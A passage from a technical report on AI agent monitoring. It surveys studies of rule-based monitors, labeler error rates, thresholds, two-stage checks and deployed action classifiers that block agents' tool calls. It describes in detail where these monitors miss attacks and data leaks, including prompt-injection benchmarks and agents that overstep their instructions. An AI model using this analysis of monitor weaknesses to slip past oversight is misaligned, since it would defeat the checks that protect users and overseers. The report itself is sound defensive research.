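The values of α and β in the running example are illustrative. Several research groups have measured labels or verdicts on agent sessions, and two measured both on the same sessions. Most of this work uses recordings, which can't show what an agent would have done after a block.

### A rule with nothing to remember

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded sessions through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules, without running an agent. The recordings were 483 attack sequences from STAC, a benchmark whose attacks chain harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence, and sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The main test used 6,680 attacked runs and 123 harmless ones, all with GPT-4o as the agent.

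Their five general rules have the form `always(risky → once(approved))`, one for each kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. In AgentDojo, however, the user sends a single message and the agent then works alone, so the recordings contain no approvals. With correct labels, `once(approved)` is false at every event, so each rule reduces to `always(not risky)` and works like a list of forbidden tools. The 70.1% detection of successful attacks and 29.3% firing on harmless runs therefore depend only on how well tool types separate attacks from ordinary work, and don't test how well the rules track earlier approvals.

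Better text extraction would not fix this. STAC's users speak more than once, and the researchers found approval-like language in 70 of its 483 conversations, but it came before the harmful step in only three. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. A rule with `once(approved)` would have approvals to check in those conversations, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't measure how well the rule detects them.

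The 29.3% also doesn't measure lost work. If the monitor had stopped a transfer, the agent might have asked the user for approval and carried on, or abandoned the task. Nobody reran the tasks to find out. The figure is based on 36 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 38%. It also depends heavily on the kind of work, since the rules fired on 79% of harmless banking runs and 11% of harmless travel runs.

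Detection has a similar weakness. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, but because no approvals exist, some of those early alarms may have been for legitimate payments or emails in a session that also contained an attack. A monitor that blocked those actions would get credit for stopping an attack it hadn't detected, as with the false latches earlier.

### Better labels, more harmless runs flagged

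To check their keyword list, the researchers labeled 54 tool names by hand without looking at any detection results. Against these labels, the list had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84. It missed 5 of the 32 correct labels (β of about 16%) and added 3 wrong ones among the 238 other combinations of tool and risk class (α of about 1.3%). These are rates per tool name, and a mistake about a name recurs on every call to that tool. The stray "ack" keyword alone caused 595 calls to be labeled as approvals.

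The researchers then replayed the same recordings with four versions of the labels:

| Labels | Successful AgentDojo attacks flagged | Harmless AgentDojo runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Keyword list, with the 54 tools corrected by hand | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keyword list, ignoring tools that fit several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |
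| Keyword list plus the classes it had missed | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |

Correcting the labels by hand increased the number of harmless runs flagged from 36 to 54. The ratio of detection to harmless firing fell from 2.4 to 1.8, so the monitor became worse at telling attacks from ordinary work. The keyword list had missed some risky tools, and harmless runs that used them had passed by luck. With correct labels, the rule required an approval that the recordings could never contain, so it flagged them. A developer who chose a labeler by its verdicts on these recordings might well pick the less accurate one.

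The earlier repair of the keyword list, which raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%, combined two changes. The first removed the false approvals, which had kept the rules from firing in both kinds of run. Detection rose to 70.2%, and harmless firing rose from 31.7% to 32.5%. The researchers then stopped the labeler from treating read-only lookups, such as a list of recent transactions, as payments. Harmless firing fell to 29.3%, and detection hardly changed. As expected from the rule's structure, false permission labels caused missed violations, while false action labels caused false alarms.

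### Imperfect labelers against models that read the whole log

Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to audit an agent. In one, the model reads the whole log and the rules in plain English, then lists the violations. In the other, the model only decides which propositions hold at each step, and a temporal monitor works out the verdicts. The logs came from agents in three simulated text environments: IPC-Trucks (a delivery-planning problem), TextWorld (a cooking game) and ScienceWorld (a set of school science experiments). A typical rule requires one package to arrive before another.

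The correct answers came from running the same monitor on perfect labels, which a program read from the simulator's state. Each method was scored over 40 runs by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Environment | Labeling accuracy, smallest model (Qwen 7B) | Labeling accuracy, five larger models |
|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | 77% | 78–79% |
| TextWorld | 87% | 98–99% |
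| ScienceWorld | 98% | 98–99% |

The monitor that used a language model as its labeler had the highest F1 in all three environments, including IPC-Trucks, where about one label in five was wrong. Even with small labelers, the monitor beat the largest models judging the log on their own. The F1 scores appear only in a chart, which shows the ranking clearly but not how many verdicts each labeling error made wrong.

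Labeling accuracy in IPC-Trucks barely changed with model size, so the errors probably don't come from a lack of ability. The labeling prompt gives the model an action, and the model decides whether the action satisfies a proposition. Several truck rules depend on facts that the action doesn't contain, such as whether a storage area is free, and a larger model doesn't receive those facts either.

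The good verdicts can be consistent with the earlier formulas. If 22% of clean events produced a false "yes", `once` would be wrong 92% of the time after ten events. But accuracy doesn't show how the errors divide between α and β, and one rule about two packages uses only a few of the propositions. The monitor also resets after every violation, so a wrong label can't make the rest of the log's verdicts wrong.

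The scoring also favors the monitor, because the correct verdicts come from the same monitor run on perfect labels, so only wrong labels can make it lose points. A model that judges the whole log can also lose points by reading an English rule differently from the researchers who translated it into logic.

Still, the judges seem to have had trouble with order. When Alamdari and colleagues gave them the correct labels at every step, their F1 did not reliably improve. A separate test on synthetic logs varied the distance between two relevant events from 1 to 1,000 steps. With a simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10 and dropped to near chance, while the strongest models remained accurate. With a more complex rule, the strongest models also became less accurate. A `once` bit, by contrast, takes the same storage whether the event happened one step earlier or 1,000.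 All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones might do better.

### Wrong under which rule?

Whether an alarm is false depends on the rule used to judge it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's log after the session to judge whether untrusted content influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It first looks for copied or paraphrased text. If it finds none, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have taken the same action if the untrusted content had been blank.

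They tested it on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and compared it with FIDES, an information-flow system by Costa and colleagues. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content should influence the action.

| Detector | Missed, of 200 scenarios with influence | False alarms, of 200 without |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 13 (6.5%) | 16 (8%) |
| FIDES | 92 (46%) | 106 (53%) |

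FIDES flagged 54% of the scenarios with influence and 53% of those without, so it did no better than chance at detecting influence. In four frameworks it flagged nothing, which accounts for 40 of its misses. In the other sixteen it flagged 68% of the scenarios with influence and 66% of those without, so it still barely distinguished between them.

But FIDES treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as strong evidence of influence, much as the running rule treats any earlier secret read as a reason to block. Many of the 106 alarms are cases of label creep and would be correct under a rule of that kind. Both systems used the same list of sources and sensitive actions, so most of the difference in false alarms probably comes from the two systems checking for different things.

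NeuroTaint's rates apply to whole sessions and can't be converted into a per-event α. If only 2% of sessions contained real influence and the rates stayed the same, 19% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 92% on the balanced benchmark. Its false alarms were also spread unevenly across frameworks, with none in nine of them. Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times and counted the majority decision, which can hide unstable behavior. If a detector had an independent 30% chance of falsely flagging a scenario in each run, the majority decision would be wrong only 16% of the time.

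TaintBench's labels can also be wrong because they describe what each scenario was designed to produce rather than what actually happened. When Cai and colleagues replaced the agent's model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before the sensitive action. Nothing leaked in those sessions, so a detector is right to report nothing, but the benchmark counts a miss.

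### When people disagree about the label

People may disagree about a label even when they can see the events. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value on 15% of calls. One of their detectors labels a session "verified" when the agent repeats an earlier calculation. One of the researchers reviewed 81 sessions and agreed with this detector on 67 (83%).

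The detector agreed with the reviewer on 83% of the 81 sessions. The reviewer found verification in only 6 of them, so a labeler that always answered "no" would have agreed 93% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it was 0.29. The detector falsely reported verification in 12 of the 75 sessions without it (16%) and missed it in 2 of the 6 sessions that had it.

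All 12 false positives occurred because the label counted any repeated calculation as a check, even one made by an agent stuck in a loop. If a developer used this label in the rule `always(answer → once(verified))` to make agents check their work before answering, an agent that got stuck and repeated a calculation would satisfy the rule without checking its work.

The reviewer chose the sessions and could see the automatic labels, so two other people labeled 40 randomly chosen sessions without seeing any labels. Their κ with the detector was 0.28 and −0.18, and their κ with each other was 0.29. The detector and the reviewers always agreed on whether the final answer was correct. "The agent verified its result" is evidently too vague for anyone to state its α and β with confidence. A narrower proposition, such as "the agent reran the calculation after questioning the result", would at least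 give people something definite to look for.

### Published error rates for secrets

The label `read_secret` is less vague than "verified", and published tests of secret scanners give a rough idea of realistic error rates. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes a test of three scanners on 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, mostly in Python. The best one reported 0.034 findings per 1,000 lines, and all ten of its findings were false. At that rate, a tool call that shows the agent 150 lines of code would produce a false "yes" about 0.5% of the time, which is the α of the running example. Gitleaks and TruffleHog reported 0.208 and 0.233 findings per 1,000 lines, which would mean an α of 3% or more if most of those were false too. Six of the ten false findings were copies of one documentation template, so these errors repeat, as in the earlier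 calculation with misread files. Four projects are too few to establish α for other code, and β is even harder to estimate. *SecretSifter* (2026) warns that its recall figure comes from one organization's applications, and that familiarity with that organization's credentials shaped the tool. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents also encounter secrets in places that source-code scanners don't cover, such as plain-language instructions and printed output. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three open language models very commonly flagged the dotenv pattern, which keeps secrets in a separate settings file, as a secret written into the code. Detectors can also disagree about what counts as a secret. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a model from a second vendor confirmed only 207 of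 247 candidate secrets, leaving 16% in dispute, twice the β of the running example.

### Session length under live blocking

An experiment on how false latches grow with session length would need long sessions, labels with known error rates and a monitor that blocks calls. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, come closest on session length and blocking. They enforced temporal rules on seven models in tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls, with 360 runs per model in each setting.

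In one setting, the system blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it with the same arguments. Compliance improved for five of the seven models, and accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points on average. In a stricter setting, the system ended the run after three violations of the same rule. This was the worst setting for four of the models, because they had no chance to recover.

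Their rules read tool names, arguments and results directly from the recorded calls, so labeling errors hardly arise. With an imperfect labeler, one false label could end the whole run under the stricter setting, since the latched monitor blocks three sends in the ten-event session with the made-up access key. The milder setting would let the agent override each false block by trying again, but agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, so many false blocks would probably stand.

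Other systems also act on live agents. Kamath and colleagues' system checks a tool call while the model is generating it and steers the model toward an allowed alternative. Alamdari and colleagues sampled an agent's possible next steps and intervened when a violation looked likely within three steps. Violations, counted using correct labels, fell without a significant loss in task performance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) briefly describes TemporalGuard, a system that applies past-time temporal logic to conversations, but the description gives no labeling error rates.

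| Experiment | Source of the labels | Label error varied? | Length varied? | Blocks live calls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kekatos and colleagues | keywords in tool names | yes, four versions | no | no |
| Alamdari and colleagues, audits | language models | yes, six models | no | no |
| Alamdari and colleagues, synthetic logs | correct by construction | no | yes, gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps | no |
| Cai and colleagues | the same lists for both detectors | no | no | no |
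| Elkoussy and Perez | recorded calls | no | yes, 2 to 50 calls | yes |

None of these experiments varied both label error and session length while blocking live calls. Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped labels at known rates while a simulated agent worked, but they used the labels to compute rewards. These studies therefore don't test the calculation that 63% of clean sessions latch in the running example.

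### A replay with gold labels

A replay can separate the labeler's errors from the rule's without a live experiment. Alamdari and colleagues' scoring already contains the main idea, which is to run the same monitor on correct labels and on the labeler's. For an agent that reads files and sends messages, the procedure would be:

1. Record complete sessions, including tool results, with blocking switched off.
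2. Have two people label each event separately for every proposition, using a written definition and without seeing the labeler's answers. Where they disagree, they settle on one label or mark the event as undecidable. These are the gold labels.
3. Run the monitor over each session twice, once on the gold labels and once on the labeler's.
4. Compare the two verdicts at every send. If only the run on the labeler's labels blocks, that is a false block. If only the gold run blocks, it is a missed violation.
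5. Ask other reviewers whether each message should have gone out. If the gold run gives the wrong answer, the rule is at fault.

Errors from the labeler and errors from the rule don't simply add up. Kekatos and colleagues' replay flagged 36 harmless runs with keyword labels and 54 with hand-corrected labels. Subtracting the second count from the first would give the labeler a negative share of the false alarms, because its mistakes hid some of the rule's. Both counts should be reported.

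Replacing the labels for one proposition at a time shows where the errors come from. The table uses the running example with one send at event 200 and a labeler that misses 5% of sends. The session with a leak contains one secret read.

| `read_secret` labels | `send` labels | Send blocked in a clean session | Leak allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | gold | 0% | 0% |
| labeler | gold | 63% | 3.0% |
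| gold | labeler | 0% | 5% |
| labeler | labeler | 60% | 7.8% |

If leaks matter most, this developer should repair the `send` labels first, although nearly all the false blocks come from `read_secret`.

To study length, a tester can cut the same sessions off at 50, 100 and 200 events. The tester can also flip gold labels at chosen rates, independently in one test and file by file in another, and compare the results with the 63% and 18% calculated earlier. On long logs, MonPoly processed more than 400,000 events per second in Kekatos and colleagues' tests. At that rate, it could check 1,000 sessions of 200 events with 1,000 different sets of flips in under ten minutes.

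The hand labeling takes much more work. Estimating a β of 8% to within three percentage points takes about 310 true secret reads. If 2% of sessions contain one, finding that many requires nearly 16,000 ordinary sessions. Planting test credentials in the agent's files avoids this, and an exact text match then gives the gold label without hand labeling. But planted keys may be easier to recognize than real ones, which would make the estimate of β too low.

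The recordings should also include attacks. Without them, Kekatos and colleagues' simple and hardened payee checks would have scored the same in a replay. A planted line fooled the simple check but never the hardened one, which accepts an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent itself made.

A replay stops being realistic once the monitor blocks an action, because a real agent would have acted differently from then on. The first send at which the two runs disagree is solid evidence, but later disagreements are weaker. Measuring lost work requires live agents, with tasks randomly assigned to a monitor with correct labels or to one with deliberate labeling errors.

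Adeniji and colleagues found that experiments of this kind can overstate the harm from errors. Each calculator call had the same chance of returning a wrong result, so agents that struggled and made more calls also received more wrong results. For one model, sessions with a wrong result scored about 26 percentage points below the others, but the gap was 8.4 points when they compared sessions only by whether the first call was wrong. A researcher testing labeling errors can avoid this bias by deciding before each session whether a false "yes" will occur, and at which event.

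Each task also needs several runs. Adeniji and colleagues ran 432 questions twice on one model, with identical settings meant to make its answers repeatable, and the model got 8% of them right in only one of the two runs. With one run per task, it would be hard to tell whether a monitor had reduced the agent's completed work by a few percent.

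## Where should the labeler's threshold be set, and does a second check help?

A replay measures α and β for a labeler at one setting, but many labelers can be adjusted. A trained classifier usually returns a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the score counts as "yes". Raising the threshold produces fewer false "yes" labels but more missed secrets. Plotting α against β for every threshold gives the labeler's trade-off curve.

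### One labeler, many pairs of error rates

Suppose the scores of clean events follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 0, and the scores of secret reads follow one centered on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2.58, 0.5% of clean events score above the threshold and 7.7% of secret reads score below it, which is close to the running example. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold while keeping the same labeler. The last column assumes one true read and one send, at event 200.

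| Threshold | α | β | Clean 200-event sessions that latch | Leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 4.7% | 87% | 0.6% |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 63% | 2.8% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| 3.48 | 0.025% | 30% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3.89 | 0.005% | 46% | 1.0% | 45% |

Holding false latches to 1% of sessions means missing almost half of the secrets. In the earlier tables, α fell while β stayed at 8%, which requires a better labeler. To reach α = 0.005% with β still at 8%, the two bell curves would have to be 5.3 standard deviations apart instead of 4.

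Real scores are unlikely to be this tidy, especially in the far tail where α has to lie. If one clean event in 1,000 contains a sample key that scores just like a real one, the threshold of 3.89 latches 11% of clean sessions instead of 1%.

A change in threshold can also be mistaken for a better labeler. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, a separate model that judges an agent's tool calls against a written policy. Before training, the same model with the same prompt let a violating call through in 19.6% of attack episodes and blocked something in 3.6% of harmless ones. After ten rounds of training, those rates were 8.2% and 7.5%. If the guard's scores for attack and harmless episodes follow bell curves of equal width, these rates put the centers of the curves 2.7 standard deviations apart before training and 2.8 after. On scenarios from groups that the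 training data didn't cover, the distance is 3.0 both before and after. This rough estimate suggests that most of the gain came from the guard blocking more readily. Shang and colleagues note that they did not calibrate the systems to block harmless episodes at the same rate.

### The cost of a session

To choose a point on the curve, a developer has to say how bad each error is. Let B be the cost of wrongly blocking a send, L the cost of a leak and π the share of sessions in which the agent truly reads a secret. With one send, at event n, the expected cost of labeling errors in a session is

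cost = (1 − π) × B × [1 − (1 − α)^n] + π × L × β × (1 − α)^(n−1)

The first term covers clean sessions that latch, and the second covers secret reads that the labeler misses when no false "yes" latches the session anyway. A correct block adds to neither term, since perfect labels would block the same message.

Take π = 2% and a leak that costs 100 times as much as a blocked message, and measure everything in blocked messages. Allowing every message costs 2.0 per session and blocking every message costs 0.98. The running example's threshold of 2.58 costs 0.68. The best threshold depends on the length of the session:

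| Session length | Best threshold | α | β | Clean sessions that latch | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 events | 2.74 | 0.31% | 10% | 14% | 0.32 |
| 200 events | 3.04 | 0.12% | 17% | 21% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 events | 3.36 | 0.04% | 26% | 32% | 0.67 |

If a developer tunes the labeler's threshold on 50-event sessions and keeps it for 1,000-event sessions, the loss is 0.94 per session, only slightly less than from blocking every message.

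The threshold rises because each extra clean event is another chance to latch, while the number of secrets to catch stays the same. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero shows how fast it rises. Apart from a correction for leaks that false latches stop by accident, the best threshold is the score at which

(density of secret reads) / (density of clean events) = n × (1 − π) × B / (π × L)

The right-hand side is proportional to n, so for these bell curves, doubling the session length raises the threshold by about 0.17, or slightly less with the correction. This assumes long sessions are no more likely to contain a secret than short ones. If π grows in proportion to n, the two effects nearly cancel and the threshold hardly moves.

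Tuning on single events can set the threshold too low or too high. On a test set with equal numbers of secrets and clean events, the most accurate threshold is 2.0, where α and β are both 2.3%. The labeler is then 97.7% accurate but latches 99% of clean 200-event sessions. On a test set with the true base rate of one secret in 10,000 events, the most accurate threshold is 4.3, and the labeler misses 62% of secrets. Tuning on single events gives about the right threshold only if the developer weights each false "yes" by all the sends it will block and each missed secret by the harm from the leak.

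When a leak is much worse than a blocked message, even the best threshold can be of little use. If a leak is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold for 200 events latches 93% of clean sessions, and its loss is 0.96, compared with 0.98 for blocking everything. A developer in that position may as well drop the labeler and ask the user about every message.

### Thresholds for whole sessions

A latching monitor is true exactly when the highest score so far has passed the threshold. The developer can therefore take the highest score from each of many clean sessions and choose the threshold that only 1% of those maxima exceed. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) similarly scores each conversation by its highest running risk, but sets the threshold to catch 90% of the risky conversations in a validation set. It reports the share of harmless conversations that exceed that threshold.

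The highest score in each session reflects any repetition in the errors. If a clean session contains only 40 distinct files and the labeler always gives the same file the same score, the threshold that holds false latches to 1% is 3.48 instead of 3.89, and the labeler misses 30% of secrets instead of 46%.

A monitor that tracks a belief can put the threshold there instead. If the belief is b, allowing a message costs b × L on average and blocking it costs (1 − b) × B, so the monitor should block when

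b > B / (B + L)

If a leak is 100 times as bad as a blocked message, the threshold is about 1%. Session length doesn't appear in the formula because a longer session already raises b. The threshold can also vary by message, so that a public post is blocked at a lower belief than a note to one colleague.

A threshold on the belief makes sense when the labeler's scores can be converted into reliable probabilities and weak signals from several unrelated files should add up. Twenty such files with a 0.1% chance each give a belief of about 2%, which is enough to block, although none would be labeled "yes" on its own. But then no single witness event explains the block, so a reviewer has no one file to check. If the labeler makes confident mistakes, such as scoring a sample key like a real one, the belief will be wrong too, and a second check of the file will help more than a threshold on the belief.

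### Re-checking the witness events

A more careful check, such as a larger model that reads the whole file and its surroundings, may be too slow or expensive for every event. It only has to look at the events that are about to cause a block:

1. The cheap labeler runs on every event, and the monitor records the position of every "yes", including those after the first.
2. When the monitor is about to block a send, the careful check rereads the recorded events.
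3. If it confirms at least one of them, the block stands. If it rejects them all, the monitor clears its bit and lets the message through.

Suppose the careful check wrongly confirms 5% of clean events and wrongly rejects 2% of true secret reads, and that its errors are independent of the cheap labeler's. A clean event then counts as a secret read only if both get it wrong, so α falls from 0.5% to 0.025%, and the share of clean 200-event sessions that latch falls from 63% to 4.9%. A true read counts only if both recognize it, so β rises from 8% to 1 − 0.92 × 0.98, or 9.8%. Raising the cheap labeler's threshold enough to reach the same 4.9% without the second check would have raised β to 30%.

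A clean session has one false "yes" on average, so the careful check runs about once per session instead of 200 times.

The share of leaks allowed at event 200 rises from 3.0% to 9.4%, a larger increase than in β, because the monitor no longer stops leaks by accident. Even so, the expected cost per session is 0.24, half that of the best threshold alone.

The careful check can only remove "yes" labels, so it can't recover anything the labeler misses. It is therefore worth lowering the labeler's threshold. At a threshold of 2.33, with α = 1% and β = 4.7%, the labeler and the careful check together latch 9.5% of clean sessions and miss 6.6% of secret reads, with about two careful checks per session.

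The monitor also has to store the careful check's results. If it reruns the check at every blocked send, a true witness event has a fresh 2% chance of rejection each time, which gives a 7.8% chance of at least one rejection over four attempts.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a related design with two thresholds. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scores every input, and only inputs that score between the two thresholds go to a language model, which takes more compute. The upper threshold is risky for a latching rule because a sample key that looks exactly like a real one scores above it, skips the second check and latches the session.

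### When both checks make the same mistake

The 5% in the example must be the rate at which the careful check confirms the cheap labeler's false "yes" labels. These fall on the hardest clean events, so the rate on ordinary events is a poor estimate of this one. If the careful check confirms half of those labels, 39% of clean sessions still latch. If it confirms all of them, the figure stays at 63%, and the second check only adds delay and a few misses.

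*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools that search systems for weaknesses, works through an example with two detectors whose errors are independent. The first catches 90% of real flaws and flags 30% of harmless findings. The second sees only what the first has flagged, and it catches 85% of the real flaws and flags 10% of the harmless findings. When 5% of findings are real, the second check raises the share of alarms that are correct from 14% to 57%. The paper requires the second check to use a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule, and calls two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". For `read_secret`, a different kind of check could query the service that issued a key to see whether the key is live.

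Measurements from a deployed product suggest that this advice is too strict. In automatic mode, a two-stage classifier decides which actions Anthropic's coding agent may take. Both stages use the same model and the same prompt, except for the final instruction. The first stage immediately answers yes or no and is told to err toward blocking. The second reasons step by step about whatever the first flagged.

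| Set of actions | Error measured | Quick answer alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage confirmed only about 5% of the false alarms, as in the worked example, although it used the same model as the first stage. Quick answers that lean toward "yes" probably include many mistakes that brief reasoning corrects. But reasoning also overturned a larger share of correct blocks than in the example, about 11% on the 52 real actions and 4% on the synthetic thefts. With only 52 actions, the 17% has a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%.

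### Checking the message instead

Re-checking a witness event settles whether the agent saw a secret. FlowSeal, which Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) present in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, instead checks whether the outgoing message reveals one. Its users register sensitive records and their owners in advance, and the system treats all of these records as read from the start. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares something. Messages to approved recipients pass, and messages to blacklisted recipients are blocked. For any other recipient without permission to see the records, a separate language model receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and returns SAFE or BLOCKED.

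In this report's terms, the monitor is permanently latched, so its β is zero for registered records and only the check on the message separates safe messages from unsafe ones. Under the paper's confidentiality theorem, a message derived from a protected record can reach an outside recipient only if the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The theorem does not cover unregistered tokens, such as one that turns up in a log.

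Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a fixed answer to see how much the checker contributed. The leak figures come from an attack in which the agent is asked to fill in its part of a shared document.

| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working as designed | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always returns BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always returns SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

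The working checker lowers task completion by seven percentage points and stops nearly all the leaks. When the checker always blocks, completion falls to zero, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the records' owners ignored all requests for permission. Always blocking should not leak more than the working checker does, so a one-point difference is probably noise.

The ordinary tasks needed no private information. In another test, the owners consented to share their records. FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of these legitimate disclosures, while four defenses based on prompts or on a filter for outgoing messages completed 61% to 86%. FlowSeal completed fewer mainly because its agent asked for consent less often.

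This check resolves label creep as well as false latches, so it can allow a message that doesn't use the secret even when the agent did read it. But it has the same weakness as content filters, and Shim and colleagues report that paraphrased values sometimes get past the checker. The chance of a miss also grows with each leaking message in a session. If a checker wrongly passes 2% of leaking messages and its errors are independent, it will let through at least one of ten 18% of the time.

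### Release rules

SafeFlow, by Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), attaches markings such as "credential access" to a request and copies them along every message and delegation among agents. The system holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data outside or deleting it, until it has examined the whole workflow. It releases a held action only if the task requires it, its target is authorized, and the path leading to it matches no forbidden pattern. A model may point to evidence, but its opinion cannot remove a marking or release an action.

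Language models produce some of the records that these fixed rules read, so labeling errors can enter before the rules run. Dai and colleagues describe an employee who legitimately sends data to an approved destination. If the authorization record is missing, SafeFlow holds the message back. SafeFlow also misses a leak when the log doesn't link a read to the later send.

Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time with SafeFlow and 69.3% without it, while 5.9% of harmless runs ended in a false alarm. The number of kinds of marking worked much like a threshold:

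| Kinds of marking | Attacks that succeed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.1% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| 14 | 8.9% | 7.4% |

Going from four kinds to ten halves the attacks and adds less than one false alarm per 100 harmless runs. The last four kinds add almost as many false alarms as the number of attacks they prevent.

These workflows had only 3 to 10 steps. If they all had 10 steps and false alarms arose independently at each step, a 200-step workflow would trigger at least one false alarm about 70% of the time. Dai and colleagues didn't test workflows of that length.

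### Proving that α is tiny

Whichever design a developer picks, the target for α has to be tested. If a labeler's true error rate is α, the chance of seeing no false "yes" in N independent clean events is (1 − α)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives the largest α that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

α ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

To bound α at 0.005%, the tester needs 60,000 clean events, or 300 clean sessions of 200 events each, with no false "yes". One false "yes" raises the requirement to about 95,000 events.

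Published results often fall well short of this. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on a security layer for agents, reports a 0% false positive rate because the layer blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. That result is compatible with an α of 5.8%, at which practically every 200-event session would latch. With a classifier switched on for all types of action, the same system blocked 18 of the 50. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes tests of 10,000 samples each. With no false positives, its slightly stricter formula gives an upper bound of 0.038%, so up to 7.4% of 200-event sessions could still latch.

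Review takes less work than one might expect from these numbers. When secrets are rare, a person only needs to check the "yes" answers, and a labeler with α = 0.5% gives about 300 of them in 60,000 clean events. Running a careful second check on those 300 events also measures how often it repeats the first labeler's mistakes, without assuming that their errors are independent.

### Error rates of deployed classifiers

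Two large developers have published figures for classifiers that approve or block a coding agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's 0.4% false-block rate comes from tool calls by its own employees. File reads, searches and edits inside the project skip its classifier. If the classifier judged 50 actions in a session and its errors were independent, 18% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false block. If it judged all 200 events of a session, 55% would.

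OpenAI's version is Auto-review, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026). In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can act without review. The reviewing model judged the other 720 and denied 7. At those rates, a 200-action session has about 14 reviewed actions and a 13% chance of at least one denial. Some of the denials were presumably right, so the share of sessions with a false denial is lower. The denial rate per session is low more because the sandbox leaves few actions to review than because the model is accurate, since it denies about 1% of the actions it reviews. The model missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

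Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Anthropic's classifier on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. It blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it judged and allowed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never saw. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's figures to a different workload and don't treat it as a contradiction.

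| Classifier | Rate per judged action | Judged actions in a session | Sessions with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick answer alone | 8.5% false blocks | 50 | 99% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.4% false blocks | 50 | 18% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.4% false blocks | 200 | 55% |
| Anthropic, ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 31.9% false blocks | 5 | 85% |
| OpenAI Auto-review | 1% denials, right or wrong | 14 | 13% |

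All these conversions assume independent errors. One published session count gives a rough check. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of one customer's session transcripts contained a denial. If every denial were a mistake made at the 0.4% rate, this would imply 26 judged actions per session. Sessions at that company may be longer if its denials cluster, and the sample does not show how many denials were right.

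The clustering of errors within episodes affects how per-call error rates translate into per-episode rates. Shang and colleagues report both rates for two guards that only allow or block, tested on the same calls. One wrongly blocked 2.4% of compliant calls and blocked at least one call in 2.8% of harmless episodes. The other had rates of 4.7% and 12.2%. If errors were independent, the first guard's rates would imply about 1.2 calls per episode and the second's about 2.7, although both guards judged the same episodes. The per-call rates also include compliant calls from attack episodes, which may explain part of the difference.

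Neither company's classifier latches. A denied agent receives the reason and can try another way, and Anthropic's agent stops for a person only after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says this makes its false positives survivable. If errors were independent, about one 200-action session in 80,000 would have three false denials in a row. But an agent that rewords a harmless command may well be misjudged the same way again. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false denial, 18% of 200-action sessions would reach the limit of three in a row.

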